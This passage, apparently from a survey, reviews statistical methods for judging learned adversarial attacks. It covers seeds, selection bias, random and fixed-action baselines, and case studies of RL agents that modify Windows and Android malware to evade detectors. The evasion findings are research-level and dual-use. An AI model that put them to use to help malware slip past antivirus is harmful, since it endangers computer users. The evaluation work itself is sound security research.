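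#### Training runs

Anderson and colleagues trained one agent per collection, so we can't tell from their results how much a second training run would have differed. A single run can be misleading. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same objective and measured how strongly its behaviour depended on a certain input. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant on its own, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two.

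Testing a policy on more items can't show how much results vary between training runs. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts it, 200 evaluation questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds". Suppose five trained policies succeed on 50%, 61%, 47%, 58% and 54% of the same 200 apple photos, and the random agent's success rate, measured over many runs, is 40%. The trained policies beat the random agent by 14 points on average. Treating their results as 1,000 independent episodes gives a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Treating them as five policies gives a margin of 7 points, which is the right figure for a claim about the training method.

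### How many policies to train

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that a comparison between two trained arms needs about 16 seeds per arm to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These numbers imply a standard deviation of about 5 points in success rate between training runs.

A comparison with a random agent needs fewer training runs, because only the learned policy's results vary between them. If the random agent's rate is known precisely from repeated runs, the same formula gives about 8 trained policies to detect a 5-point gain, 22 for 3 points and 50 for 2. A 1-point gain like the one on VirusShare would take nearly 200. The smaller figures are slightly too low, because a few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

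Published recommendations differ on how many training runs are needed. McFadden and colleagues ask for at least 5 in security research and encourage 20 or 50. Patterson and colleagues consider 5 insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases. They give an example in which a standard learning algorithm failed badly in about 5% of runs. A set of ten runs would include no such failure 60% of the time, and the results would then look better and more consistent than they should. In *CRAX* (2026), which ran 20 seeds on eight robot-control tasks, the average margin of error was about 90% of the score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

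With a standard deviation of 5 points, five policies are enough to detect a gain of 8 points or more with 80% power. Five is therefore a reasonable minimum for attacks with large gains, but too few for attacks that beat the random agent by a few points. Training five policies would still improve on common practice, since 38 of the 66 security papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed did not discuss multiple training runs or variance.

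Even 20 runs of each version may be too few to show which is better. McFadden and colleagues retrained Link, an agent that looks for security flaws in web applications, 20 times with its original description of the state and 20 times with a more detailed one. Link found 75.2% of the flaws with the original description (95% interval 59.4 to 90.9) and 85.3% with the detailed one (76.7 to 94.0). They describe the improvement as significant, but if the runs were independent, the interval for the 10-point difference would run from roughly −8 to 28, so the data are also compatible with no improvement.

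Researchers also have to decide how to summarise the runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarter of the scores and averages the rest. They calculate its confidence interval with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing runs many times and measures how much the result varies. Patterson and colleagues object that dropping the worst runs of a single algorithm can hide real failures. The ordinary mean is the safer choice for a policy gain, because an attacker who trains one policy may get one of the bad ones. Researchers should report each policy's individual results alongside the mean.

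### The best of many policies against one random run

Researchers usually train several versions of a policy, with different learning rates, rewards and network sizes, and report the one that did best. If they choose it on the same items they use for the final result, its reported success rate will be too high, an error known as maximisation bias.

If training achieves nothing, every policy has the random agent's 40% chance of success on each photo. A success rate measured on 200 photos will typically be off by 3.5 percentage points, so the best of several policies will usually score above 40% by luck.

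| Policies tried | Expected rate of the best | Apparent policy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 0 points |
| 5 | 44.0% | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 46.5% | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 48.7% | 8.7 points |

If researchers test 20 useless policies and pick the best one, its apparent gain is larger than any in the 2018 malware comparison. McNemar's test does not correct for this selection, because it assumes that the researchers picked the policy before seeing the results.

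The usual remedy is to choose the settings on one set of items, then train new policies with those settings and new seeds, and test them on items that played no part in the choice. Only these test results count towards the comparison with the random policy. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) also recommends separating tuning seeds from test seeds, and notes that readers can seldom tell which seeds a paper used for which purpose. Retraining matters because others can reuse good settings but not a lucky seed. If the claim is only about one finished policy, retraining is unnecessary, but the new items are still essential.

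Selection can also happen within a single training run. Agarwal and colleagues compared two Atari-playing methods, CURL and DER. CURL's published scores were based on the maximum over evaluations, while DER's were based on performance at the end of training. When DER was scored the same way as CURL, it did much better than CURL. An attack paper that reports whichever saved version of its policy did best on the test photos gives that policy the same advantage over a random agent.

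Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known result for Soft Actor-Critic, a learning algorithm, on a simulated running robot. The original paper used 5 runs. They used 30, and their results varied more than the published ones. They came closest to the published results by deliberately keeping only the best 5 of the 30 runs, though this doesn't prove that the original team selected its runs. When Patterson and colleagues also tuned the rival algorithm properly, it matched and probably beat Soft Actor-Critic, as long as neither began with a period of random exploration.

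A random agent has no settings to tune, so reporting the best of several policies usually favours the learned policy. Testing the selected policy on fresh items against the average of many random runs is better than comparing the best of 20 policies with the best of 20 random runs, because both of those results are lucky.

Testing several targets or datasets raises the chance of a lucky result. With four independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. Holm's correction keeps that chance to at most 5% by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *SIR* applies this correction across its nine comparisons. When an experiment has more than two arms on the same items, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired analysis to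 all of them at once.

Reveron-Fonseca took the strictest precaution by keeping 64 new maps sealed until the analysis plan was final. On the earlier test maps, the network with memory had beaten a smaller one without memory by 25 points, leading on 29 of 30 seeds and tying on the other. On the sealed maps, a memoryless network as large as the one with memory came within 3.3 points of it when its input included the number of steps elapsed. The original difference was too large and consistent to be luck, but most of it came from tracking elapsed steps.

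## Controls that lie between random and learned

A clear gain over the random agent shows that training helped, but not what the trained agent learned. Most of the advantage of Reveron-Fonseca's network with memory came from keeping track of the time, although the network looked as if it had learned to remember. Similarly, a learned attack may have learned to read each item and plan several steps ahead, or it may have found one good action and repeated it, as the malware attack MERLIN did.

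Suppose blurring fools the fruit program on every red apple, shifting the colours fools it on every green apple, and the other six edits do nothing. Half the photos show red apples. The table gives the success rates of five policies, assuming that a failed edit doesn't affect the next one.

| Policy | One try | Two tries |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice among eight edits | 12.5% | 23% |
| Always blur | 50% | 50% |
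| Blur or shift colours, equally often at random | 50% | 75% |
| Blur first, then shift colours | 50% | 100% |
| Look at the photo, then choose | 100% | 100% |

With two tries, the policy that uses the photo beats uniform choice by 77 points, but trying two edits in a fixed order works just as well without the photo. With one try, the policy's lead is 87.5 points, of which 37.5 come from using a generally good edit and 50 from choosing the edit based on the photo. A comparison with uniform choice can't separate these two gains. Researchers therefore need further controls that each test a simpler explanation for the learned policy's success.

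| Control | How it acts | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best single action | repeats one action on every item | training only found one strong action |
| Fixed frequencies, or a bandit | prefers some actions, whatever the state | training only found out which actions are better overall |
| Fixed schedule | runs the same sequence on every item | training only found a good order |
| Untrained policy | runs the network with its initial weights | the network did well before any learning |
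| State-blind policy | trains without information about the state | the state adds nothing |
| Shuffled states | runs the trained policy on states from other moments | the trained policy makes no use of the state |
| Frozen policy on new items | stops learning and attacks unseen items | the policy memorised its items, or later items were easier |

### Policies that ignore the state

Repeating the best single action takes the least compute of these controls. Researchers run each action separately on the training items, pick the most successful one, and repeat it on each test item until it succeeds or they reach the limit. If a mask rules that action out, they use the next best one. Choosing the action on the test items would give this control an advantage from luck, just as reporting the best of 20 trained policies does for the learned arm.

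*The Arcade Learning Environment* used 37 simple agents as baselines: one that chose actions at random, 18 that each repeated one of the 18 possible actions, and 18 that each repeated one action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. In the game Seaquest, random play scored 108, the best constant agent 160, the best slightly randomised agent 451, and the best learner 665. The slightly randomised agent therefore closed 62% of the gap between random play and the best learner without using the screen. In H.E.R.O., random play scored 712 and the best constant agent 0. Because the best constant agent can score far below random play, it should be used alongside the random agent, not instead of it.

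Another control draws actions at random with fixed probabilities. The simplest version sets each action's probability to the fraction of the time the learned policy chose it. This keeps the policy's overall action frequencies but removes any link between an action and the state or step.

A bandit algorithm learns from its own results which actions to prefer. The name comes from a gambler who must find out which of several slot machines pays best. Song and colleagues treat each malware modification as one of these machines and choose among them by Thompson sampling. For each action, the program keeps a success count and a failure count, both starting at 1. It then draws a random number for each action from a Beta distribution with those counts as its parameters, and takes the action with the highest number. Most draws fall near the action's observed success rate. An action with nine successes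 and eleven failures has an average draw of 10/22, or 0.45. An untried action's draw is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so it is the higher of the two 55% of the time. As evidence accumulates, the draws vary less and the program settles on the best actions.

Song and colleagues argue that a bandit suits malware because knowing the state adds little. Many modifications produce the same file in any order, and when they stripped successful attacks of unnecessary changes, usually only one or two were left. On the same action set, their bandit did much better than random choice, while a tree search that used the state did barely better. This doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring the state, because the bandit also reused content that had worked before and credited only the changes that mattered. A better comparison would be with an otherwise identical bandit that could see the state.

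A fixed schedule can perform surprisingly well. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) made five simulated robots walk or swim by giving each joint a repeating motion that did not depend on sensor readings. After they tuned about a dozen numbers per robot, their results were comparable to those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm whose networks had about 800 times as many parameters. Soft Actor-Critic, another learning algorithm, still did better in most of the tasks, so sensor feedback helped, though less than one might expect for robots that have to keep their balance.

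In simulation, the policy learned by Soft Actor-Critic walked at 0.81 metres per second and the schedule at 0.55. The ranking reversed on a real four-legged robot, where the learned policy walked at 0.04 metres per second and the schedule at 0.36. An attack that trains on one target and then runs on another could lose its advantage in the same way, so a schedule is worth including in tests of such attacks.

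The schedule has to be the same for every item. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* tested the Brute, a program that searches for a good sequence of moves and replays it. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points, about twice as many as a DQN. But the games ran identically every time, and the Brute failed when small random disturbances were added. An image classifier also gives the same answer every time, so a sequence that works on one photo will always work on that photo, and a separate sequence for each photo would amount to a list of known answers.

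### Removing or shuffling the state

A state-blind policy trains with the same algorithm, budget and reward as the learned policy, but its input never changes. A DQN trained this way will end up always picking the same allowed action, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value. A policy that outputs probabilities can learn a mixture of actions. If the step number is the one input that varies, either kind can learn a schedule of actions.

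Blanking out the state of a finished policy avoids retraining, but it could greatly overstate how useful the state is, because the policy may have come to depend on information it doesn't need. Raffin and colleagues found this kind of dependence in policies trained with Soft Actor-Critic. The policies quickly got worse when they added noise to one sensor, but a new policy trained with the noise from the start learned to ignore the sensor and still did well.

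Shuffling states is a less drastic test of a trained policy. At each step, the policy receives a state from another photo or another moment, so its input looks realistic but is unrelated to the current situation. It should still choose each action about as often as before. The action mask must come from the real state, or the policy will waste steps on invalid actions.

Even a large drop after shuffling doesn't show that an attack needs the state. Suppose a set of photos has equal numbers of red and green apples. Blurring succeeds on 60% of the red apples and 50% of the green ones, while shifting the colours succeeds on 10% of the red apples and 52% of the green ones. A learned policy that gets one try per photo blurs the red apples and shifts the colours of the green ones, and succeeds on 56% of photos. With shuffled states, it is equally likely to choose either edit whatever the apple's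 colour, and succeeds on 43%. The 13-point drop shows that the policy uses the apple's colour. But a policy that blurs every photo succeeds on 55%, so using the colour adds only one point.

### RLGPA

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) ran nearly all of these controls on a single attack in *RLGPA*, which is unusually informative about what a learned policy adds.

The target is an image classifier that returns only a label. The attack must make it return a particular wrong label while changing as few of the image's colour values as possible. It starts from an image that already gets that label but differs from the original in many values. The executor then restores the original values one group at a time. It queries the target after each change, keeps the change if the target still returns the wrong label, and undoes it otherwise.

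The policy chooses how the executor selects the next groups. The Primary method starts with the values that differ least from the original. The Safe method forms random groups and starts with those that differ most. The Memory method gives priority to values from groups that it has already restored successfully on the same image. Combined with different group sizes, these methods give seven actions, each running up to 32 queries. The policy is a DQN whose state consists of 56 numbers about the attack's progress, the remaining budget and the recent results of each action. The state does not include the image, and the policy keeps learning from one image to the next.

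The controls used 100 CIFAR-10 images with 2,000 queries each. Every arm had the same starting points and executor. An attack counted as a success if it ended with no more than about 30 of an image's 3,072 colour values changed.

| Arm | Success rate | Mean changed values | p, compared with learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 59% | 35.6 | – |
| Best fixed action (Memory, middle group size) | 57% | 33.7 | 0.85 |
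| Deterministic schedule | 50% | 33.5 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled states, average of five runs | 48% | 45.4 | below 0.05 in each run |
| Uniform random | 46% | 38.0 | 0.003 |
| State-blind | 44% | 82.0 | below 0.001 |
| Untrained network | 21% | 112.3 | below 0.001 |

The learned policy beats uniform random choice by 13 points, but it beats the best fixed action by only 2. The fixed action and the schedule also changed fewer values on average than the learned policy, although the learned policy had the lowest median. Letting the network finish learning first would probably not have changed these results much. A policy that Zhou and colleagues trained on 120 other images and then froze succeeded on 58% of the 100 images, though it had the lowest average number of changed values, at 29.6.

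The p-values come from paired Wilcoxon tests, apparently on the number of changed values per image rather than on success. The gains in success rate are less certain. If the arms are treated as independent, the 95% interval is −1 to 27 points for the 13-point gain and −12 to 16 for the 2-point gain. A paired analysis of successes might narrow these intervals. The experiment doesn't rule out a useful advantage over the best fixed action, but it gives little evidence of one.

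#### Does the policy use the state?

The learned policy left fewer values changed than the state-blind version on 66 images, the same number on nine and more on 25. Zhou and colleagues conclude from these counts and the shuffled runs that the policy uses the state and has not merely learned to prefer some actions overall.

The shuffled runs support the claim that this network's choices depend on the state. With shuffled states, its success rate was only two points above uniform choice, so its overall preferences helped little without the right timing. When the researchers removed only the information about phase and remaining budget, the rate fell to 50%. Removing the record of which actions had worked lowered it less, to 54%. The most useful information may have been how far the attack had progressed, which a good schedule could partly replace.

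The state-blind result is a poor estimate of what an attack can do without the state. Always choosing the same action is also a state-blind policy, and it succeeded on 57% of the images, against 44% for the blinded network. The blinded network may have done worse because it was trained with the state and blinded afterwards, as the paper's term "state-blind inference" suggests, although a network trained without the state could also have learned to prefer the wrong action. The attack's 15-point lead over the blinded network therefore exaggerates the value of the state, since its lead over the best state-blind policy, the constant action, is two points.

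Even the fixed action adapts to the image, because the Memory method records which restorations worked on the current image and uses that record to choose the next ones. Much of the adaptation to individual images happens inside the executor, whichever policy is used, which may be why switching between actions adds so little.

The rest of the executor, which forms new groups after every action, matters even more. When Zhou and colleagues kept the original groups throughout, the learned policy's success rate dropped from 59% to 21%. That loss is almost three times what the policy gains over random choice. In their main comparison, on a separate set-up, RLGPA succeeded on 61% of CIFAR-10 images and the best rival attack on 25%. Most of that lead probably comes from the executor, since uniform random choice reached 46% with it.

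#### The frozen test

An attack that learns as it goes could appear to improve only because the later images are easier. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues set aside 20 images for testing, trained the network on up to 120 others, and saved copies of it during training. Before testing each copy, they turned off exploration and all learning, and they checked that its parameters did not change during the test.

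| Training images | Success on the 20 test images | Median changed values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 165 |
| 20 | 45% | 41.5 |
| 40 | 60% | 23 |
| 80 | 55% | 21.5 |
| 120 | 65% | 21.5 |

Zhou and colleagues chose the copy trained on 40 images based on its results on 20 images used for neither training nor testing. It left fewer values changed than the untrained network did on all 20 test images. If training made no difference, a result that one-sided would occur about twice in a million experiments (p = 0.0000019). The network had clearly learned something that carried over to new images, and Zhou and colleagues call this the primary evidence of learning.

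The trained network may still have learned only a preference for Memory. The frozen test compares it only with its untrained version, which was by far the weakest arm on the other 100 images. Running the uniform agent and the best fixed action on the same 20 images would show how much of the drop from 165 to 23 required more than that preference.

#### What Zhou and colleagues decline to claim

They conclude that the policy learned when to switch methods, that this skill is reusable, and that regrouping and the Memory method are the main mechanisms behind the attack. But they report that the policy was not significantly better than the best fixed action or the schedule, and that learning the group size had no significant benefit over fixing it or choosing it at random. Their elaborate reward was not significantly better than rewarding the number of values restored per query (59% and 56%,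 p = 0.84), so they don't claim that it is necessary.

The paper is right to state these reservations, and the first limits its conclusion more than the abstract suggests. The controls show that the network learned to use the state. But repeating a single action worked about as well, so they don't show that an attacker gains by training a network.

### An untrained network is not a random agent

Researchers sometimes use the network's initial weights as their random arm because switching learning off takes only one setting. In RLGPA, this would have raised the measured policy gain from 13 points to 38.

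The untrained network did so badly because some actions work much better than others. When Zhou and colleagues limited the learned policy to the Memory actions, it succeeded on 52% of images, compared with 36% for Primary and only 3% for Safe. A uniform agent chooses a Memory action in about two draws out of seven, which is often enough to make progress. An untrained DQN tends to choose whichever action happens to get the highest value from its initial weights. If that is a Safe action, it can use most of its budget on a method that hardly works.

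Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, analysed this tendency in a simple model where the actions are movements through space. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so an untrained one keeps moving in roughly the direction it first took. After t steps, its distance from a straight path is at most

½ · δ · Lₐ · L_π · t²

where δ is the longest possible step, Lₐ measures how strongly the next position depends on the action, and L_π how quickly the network's output changes with its position. If δ and Lₐ are 1 and L_π is 0.01, the network can stray by at most half a unit in ten steps. When Adamczyk gave the agent new random weights at every step, its path wandered instead. The analysis covers continuous actions and leaves DQNs to future work, but a network that chooses from a list can get stuck on one action for much the same reason.

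*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) tested large numbers of small networks with random weights on classic control tasks. Many performed well without learning, which showed that some popular tasks were trivial. On an attack where one action is strong, some untrained networks will select it often by chance. Comparing a trained policy with one of those networks would hide a real policy gain.

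The result of a single untrained network is therefore close to meaningless. Zhou and colleagues tested five and found the median number of changed values for each. These medians averaged 217.5, with a spread of 169.3. The best network had a median of 29, close to the trained policy's 24.5. Depending on which network served as the baseline, training would have seemed to lower the median by fewer than five changed values or by nearly 200. Untrained networks require only test queries, so testing 20 or more is often feasible, and researchers should report each network's success rate as well as the average.

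An untrained arm is still useful for measuring how far training moved the network from its starting point, and for checking whether the network's design already favours good actions. Measuring the policy gain, however, requires the uniform agent. The image attack Adversarial Agents apparently used untrained networks as its random arm, so its gains of 16 and 26 points could be too high or too low.

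### An attack where the state seems to matter

In other attacks, the controls support a stronger claim for learning. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies programs that learn simple games by playing against themselves. The attacker removes some of one player's legal moves before that player chooses. A learned policy selects which move to remove in each situation.

In Leduc poker, a small six-card game, the player averaged +0.05 per hand without an attack, −0.98 with random removal and −2.30 with learned removal. The learned attacker might have done more damage just because it interfered in more situations. To test this, Kujur ran a random attacker that interfered in exactly as many situations as the learned one, about 65. The player averaged −1.03 against the random attacker and −2.32 against the learned one, so the extra damage came from the learned attacker's choice of situations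 and moves. The same control would suit any attack where a policy can decide how often to act.

Kujur also tested an attacker that could see the betting and the shared card but not the player's own card. It lowered the result to −1.71, achieving more than half of the learned attacker's advantage over random removal. The margins of error are wide (0.58 for this attacker and 0.39 for the one with full information), so the benefit of seeing the private card is uncertain. The public information was evidently enough for a useful policy. This control is only partly blind, because the attacker still sees part of the state.

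Always removing the same action had almost no effect in a chase on a 5 × 5 grid. The fleeing player scored 0.70 without an attack, 0.71 when it could never move up, 0.04 with random removal and −0.58 with learned removal. The player took another route when it lost the same move everywhere. In another grid game, always removing "up" helped the player. Kujur reports only this one fixed action, so removing a different direction might have done more harm. The proper control would be the fixed removal that harms the player most.

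A simple rule can beat a learned policy even where the state matters. Three-card Kuhn poker has only six situations in which the attacker can interfere. With a limit of three, the result was −0.19 for random removal, −0.22 for the learned attacker and −0.29 for a rule that removed the player's best move in the three situations where this should do the most harm. The margins of error overlap, and the rule used the player's own estimates of how good each move was, which the learned attacker did not have. The rule is best treated as a sign of how much room for improvement remains.

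In this small game, whether learned or random removal did more damage depended on how many situations the attacker could interfere in. With one situation, learned removal brought the result to −0.21, while random removal left it at −0.02. With four, random removal did more damage, bringing the result to −0.41, compared with −0.28 for learned removal.

### Changing the action set and the policy together

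New attacks often combine a larger action set with a new policy. Song and colleagues found that their system outperformed two others with different sets of file modifications, but they could not tell whether the modifications or the learning algorithm explained the difference. They then compared several algorithms on their own set of modifications. The same question arises for attacks on language models when researchers add new ways of rewriting a prompt.

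Researchers can answer this with a two-by-two design that tests both action sets with both kinds of policy. In the fruit example, suppose they extend the eight edits to 40, and many of the new edits work very well on a few photos but fail on others. The success rates might be as follows.

| | Random agent | Learned policy | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 edits | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| 40 edits | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
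| Benefit of the larger set | 5 points | 25 points | |

The full attack improves on the random agent with eight edits by 40 points. Adding edits alone brings 5 points and adding learning alone brings 15, which leaves 20 points unexplained. They appear only when both changes come together, because the new edits are of little use until something matches them to the right photos. Statisticians call this an interaction, and calculate it as

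S(large, learned) − S(large, random) − S(small, learned) + S(small, random)

which is 80 − 45 − 55 + 40 = 20 points here.

The share of the 40 points credited to learning therefore depends on which change is made first. Extending the action set and then training a policy credits learning with 35 points, while training first credits it with 15. Averaging the two orders gives 25 points for learning and 15 for the edits. These add up to 40, but the average hides the fact that each change's effect depends on the other, so it is better to publish all four success rates.

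The interaction can take other forms, depending on the new edits.

| The 32 new edits | Random, 8 edits | Learned, 8 edits | Random, 40 edits | Learned, 40 edits | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on a few photos | 40% | 55% | 45% | 80% | +20 points |
| Strong on almost every photo | 40% | 55% | 85% | 90% | −10 points |
| Useless | 40% | 55% | 15% | 55% | +25 points |

If the new edits work almost everywhere, they add 45 points on their own, and learning on its own adds 15. Adding both gains to the original 40% would predict success on every photo, but the full attack reaches 90%. With the new edits in place, learning adds only 5 points, mainly because there are few failures left to prevent. Its effect is nearly the same for both sets of edits when measured by the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which learning multiplies by 1.8 with the small set and by 1.6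 with the large one.

Adding useless edits increases the policy gain from 15 to 40 points without improving the attack. Duplicating useless edits causes the same distortion. Comparing the policy with the best single action would often reveal the problem, since useless additions don't affect that action's score.

An interaction is harder to measure than a policy gain because it combines the errors of four success rates. With 200 photos in each of the four arms, the 20-point interaction has a standard error of 6.7 points and a 95% interval from 7 to 33, while the policy gain with eight edits has a standard error of 4.9 points. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the policy gain takes roughly twice as many photos, though using the same photos in all four arms helps. Each action set also needs several trained policies. A larger set usually takes longer to learn, so a policy that fails to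 benefit from it may only need more training.

In the REPLICANT experiment with Android malware, the larger action set helped the learned policy but hurt the rival tree search. Its effect differed by 36 points between the two search methods, but the experiment had no random arm.

When Zhou and colleagues gave RLGPA all seven actions, random choice succeeded on 46% of images and the learned policy on 59%. With only the two Memory actions, the learned policy succeeded on 52%, less than the 57% for always using one of them. They did not report results for random choice between the two Memory actions. If it also succeeded on about 52%, learning would have added nothing on the smaller set. Testing this on the same 100 images would take at most 200,000 queries and no training.

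## Results from malware classifiers and simulated networks

In the 2018 malware experiment by Anderson and colleagues, trained agents beat random choice by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Later malware studies that ran a random agent found a larger advantage for trained agents, although random choice often still accounted for most of the success. In simulated computer networks, by contrast, an intruder has to complete several steps in order, and random choice rarely reaches the last one.

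### Ten modifications and a yes-or-no answer

*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* trained three agents to alter malicious Windows files. Their target was a public classifier built from many small decision trees, and they could see only whether it labeled a file malicious. The agents chose from ten modifications, trained on 4,000 files and attacked 2,000 others. The paper excludes files that the classifier missed before any change, so the success rate without an attack is zero.

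| Agent | Step limit | Success rate | Average growth in file size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50 | 53.84% | 3.57% |
| DQN | 50 | 52.72% | 4.63% |
| Policy gradient, a simpler relative of PPO | 20 | 46.75% | 3.11% |
| Random | 50 | 36.88% | 1.07% |

Of PPO's 53.84 points, 36.88 are the action-set gain and 16.96 are the policy gain, so 68.5% of the best result needed no training. With close to 2,000 files per arm, the 95% interval for the policy gain is roughly 14 to 20 points. This interval accounts for the choice of files but not for variation between training runs, because each algorithm has only one final policy. The policy-gradient agent had 20 steps and the random agent had 50, so the policy-gradient agent's gain of 10 points is probably an underestimate.

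In 50 steps, a random agent draws each of the ten modifications five times on average and has about a 95% chance of drawing all of them at least once. It had therefore tried every type of change on most files where it failed, so PPO's extra successes must have come mainly from the amount, order or randomly chosen content of the changes. PPO's files grew more than three times as much as the random agent's, which suggests that it succeeded more often because it added more content. The random agent's files may also have grown less because it succeeded mostly on files that needed little added. Only four of the ten modifications add content, and two of the others undo each other. A second random agent that drew only from the four that add content might close part of the gap with PPO.

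PPO succeeded on 90% of the 1,000 validation files, which the researchers used to choose each agent's settings, and DQN succeeded on 80%. Both rates fell to about 53% on the test files, which the researchers suggest is a sign of overfitting. Luck in choosing the settings can't explain a drop that large, since a rate measured on 1,000 files is typically off by about one point. The researchers ran the random agent only on the test files. If it had also done much better on the validation files, that would have shown that the test files were harder.

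They checked whether the modifications are safe by applying each one to 100 harmless programs. Nine of the ten left at least 91 programs working as before, but the tenth left only 66. They did not check the altered malware, so the policy gain among working files depends on how often each agent used the tenth modification, which they don't report. In the same test, five of the eleven modifications in the toolkit that Anderson and colleagues had released left fewer than 25 programs working, so the 2018 success rates may include many broken files in both arms.

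#### The gain on other targets

The researchers then gave the altered files to detectors that the agents had never attacked.

| Target | PPO | Random | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based classifier used in training | 53.84% | 36.88% | 17.0 points |
| MalConv, a neural network that reads raw files | 11.41% | 7.65% | 3.8 points |
| Eight commercial antivirus products, average | 2.31% | 11.65% | −9.3 points |

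The random agent did better on all eight products. Excluding one product that missed 34% of the random agent's files, random choice still leads by 8.4% to 2.1%. Anderson and colleagues had also found that random changes lowered detections by commercial scanners about as much as trained ones did. A plausible reason is that training narrows the agent's choices to whatever affects one classifier, while random choice produces a wider mix. The paper does not say whether the products received every altered file or only those that had fooled the first classifier. If they received every file, those with which the random agent had failed to fool the first classifier would each have contained 50 mixed changes, which could account for much of its lead.

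The bandit from MAB-Malware, trained on the same classifier, evaded it with 76% of files and evaded the commercial products with 2.6%. The bandit used different modifications and content from the random agent, so its 39-point lead on the classifier can't be attributed to its choices.

### A policy that repeats one action

In *MERLIN*, Quertier, Marais and colleagues (2022) gave their agents 16 modifications and four targets: Ember, Grayscale, MalConv and a commercial antivirus product. Ember is a tree-based classifier of the same design as the one above, and Grayscale is a neural network that treats files as images. The three research classifiers returned a score after every change, but the commercial product returned only a verdict. It was also slow, so the researchers tested it with 50 files instead of 500. They trained agents with DQN and with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that learns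 a probability for each action.

| Target | Test files | Random | DQN | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | 500 | 25% | 67% | 80% |
| MalConv | 500 | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Grayscale | 500 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Commercial product | 50 | 50% | 30% | 70% |

The paper doesn't report a step limit or a success rate for unmodified files, so the random column is only an upper bound on the gain from the action set. Its introduction gives REINFORCE's result on Ember as 74.2% instead of 80%.

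Against MalConv, the trained DQN used the same modification on every file and always succeeded. Its 24-point gain over random choice came entirely from finding that modification, which a program could also have found by trying each of the 16 modifications on some practice files. Against Ember, the DQN again used only one modification and beat random choice by 42 points. REINFORCE used a mix of several and beat random choice by 55 points. An attack that ignores the file could therefore have achieved at least three quarters of REINFORCE's gain.

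On Ember, the random agent's successful attacks took seven steps on average, slightly fewer than the trained agents' seven and a half or eight. But the random agent succeeded on only a quarter of the files, presumably the easiest ones.

#### Worse than random

On the commercial product, the DQN succeeded on 15 files, the random agent on 25 and REINFORCE on 35. If the arms are treated as independent, each 20-point difference from the random agent has a 95% interval from about 1 to 39 points and a p-value of about 0.04. With Holm's correction for two comparisons, neither difference is significant.

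Quertier and colleagues nevertheless offer a sensible explanation for the DQN's result. The product gives no score, so only the last change before a success earns a reward, even if an earlier change contributed more to that success. The DQN may have learned to repeat a change that works only after others. During training, while it was still trying other actions, it succeeded on 61% of files, about twice its rate at test time. Q-learning can pass credit back to earlier steps, but it had little chance to do so with only 100 training files.

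Several of the executor's modifications insert material from a pool that the researchers collected from harmless files and, during testing, reduced to the most effective items. It is unclear which version of the pool the random agent used. If it used the reduced pool, its success rate partly reflects what the researchers learned from earlier attacks, and if it used the original, the agents being compared drew from different pools.

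### Thousands of modifications

The most thorough comparison so far is the 2026 REPLICANT study of Android malware. McFadden and colleagues attacked seven detectors, each trained on three different descriptions of an app. Depending on the description, the attacker could choose from 1,739 to 4,804 modifications. It could take up to 100 steps and make up to 20 queries per file, and the target returned only a verdict. The policy trained on a substitute detector instead of the target. The test set included only files that every detector caught before the attack.

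When the substitute had the same design as the target, REPLICANT succeeded on 96.6% of files and the random agent on 62.6%, a policy gain of 34 points. Across all 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, including very dissimilar pairs, the rates were 78.8% and 59.4%, and the gain fell to 19.4 points. The random agent's success rate was 65% of the learned policy's in the easier setting and 75% overall. These figures are averages over ten seeds, with five random runs for each, so they are much more reliable than those from earlier malware studies.

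The averages hide large differences between detectors. The next table covers substitutes of the same design and includes a bandit that McFadden and colleagues adapted from MAB-Malware.

| Detector | Random | Bandit | REPLICANT | Policy gain of REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMDA | 82.6% | 95.5% | 99.9% | 17.3 points |
| HCC | 81.6% | 96.3% | 98.7% | 17.1 points |
| SVM | 74.2% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 24.9 points |
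| Random forest | 70.7% | 76.2% | 93.3% | 22.6 points |
| DeepDrebin | 57.9% | 72.4% | 96.5% | 38.6 points |
| SecSVM | 54.3% | 94.1% | 98.2% | 43.9 points |
| DRMD | 16.8% | 66.7% | 90.2% | 73.4 points |
| Average | 62.6% | 85.6% | 96.6% | 34.0 points |

REPLICANT succeeded on at least 90% of files against every detector, so its gain over random choice depends mostly on how often random choice failed. DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, resisted random modifications far better than the others. The gain was 73 percentage points against DRMD and 17 against HCC, so the measured benefit of learning depends heavily on which detector a paper uses.

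#### How much needs the state?

The REPLICANT comparison gives every policy, including the bandit, the same modifications, so it is a better test of Song and colleagues' argument that malware attacks gain little from using the state. The bandit, which ignores the state, achieved 23 of the 34 points (68%) that REPLICANT gained over random choice. It came within five points of REPLICANT on four detectors but was 17 to 24 points behind on the random forest, DeepDrebin and DRMD.

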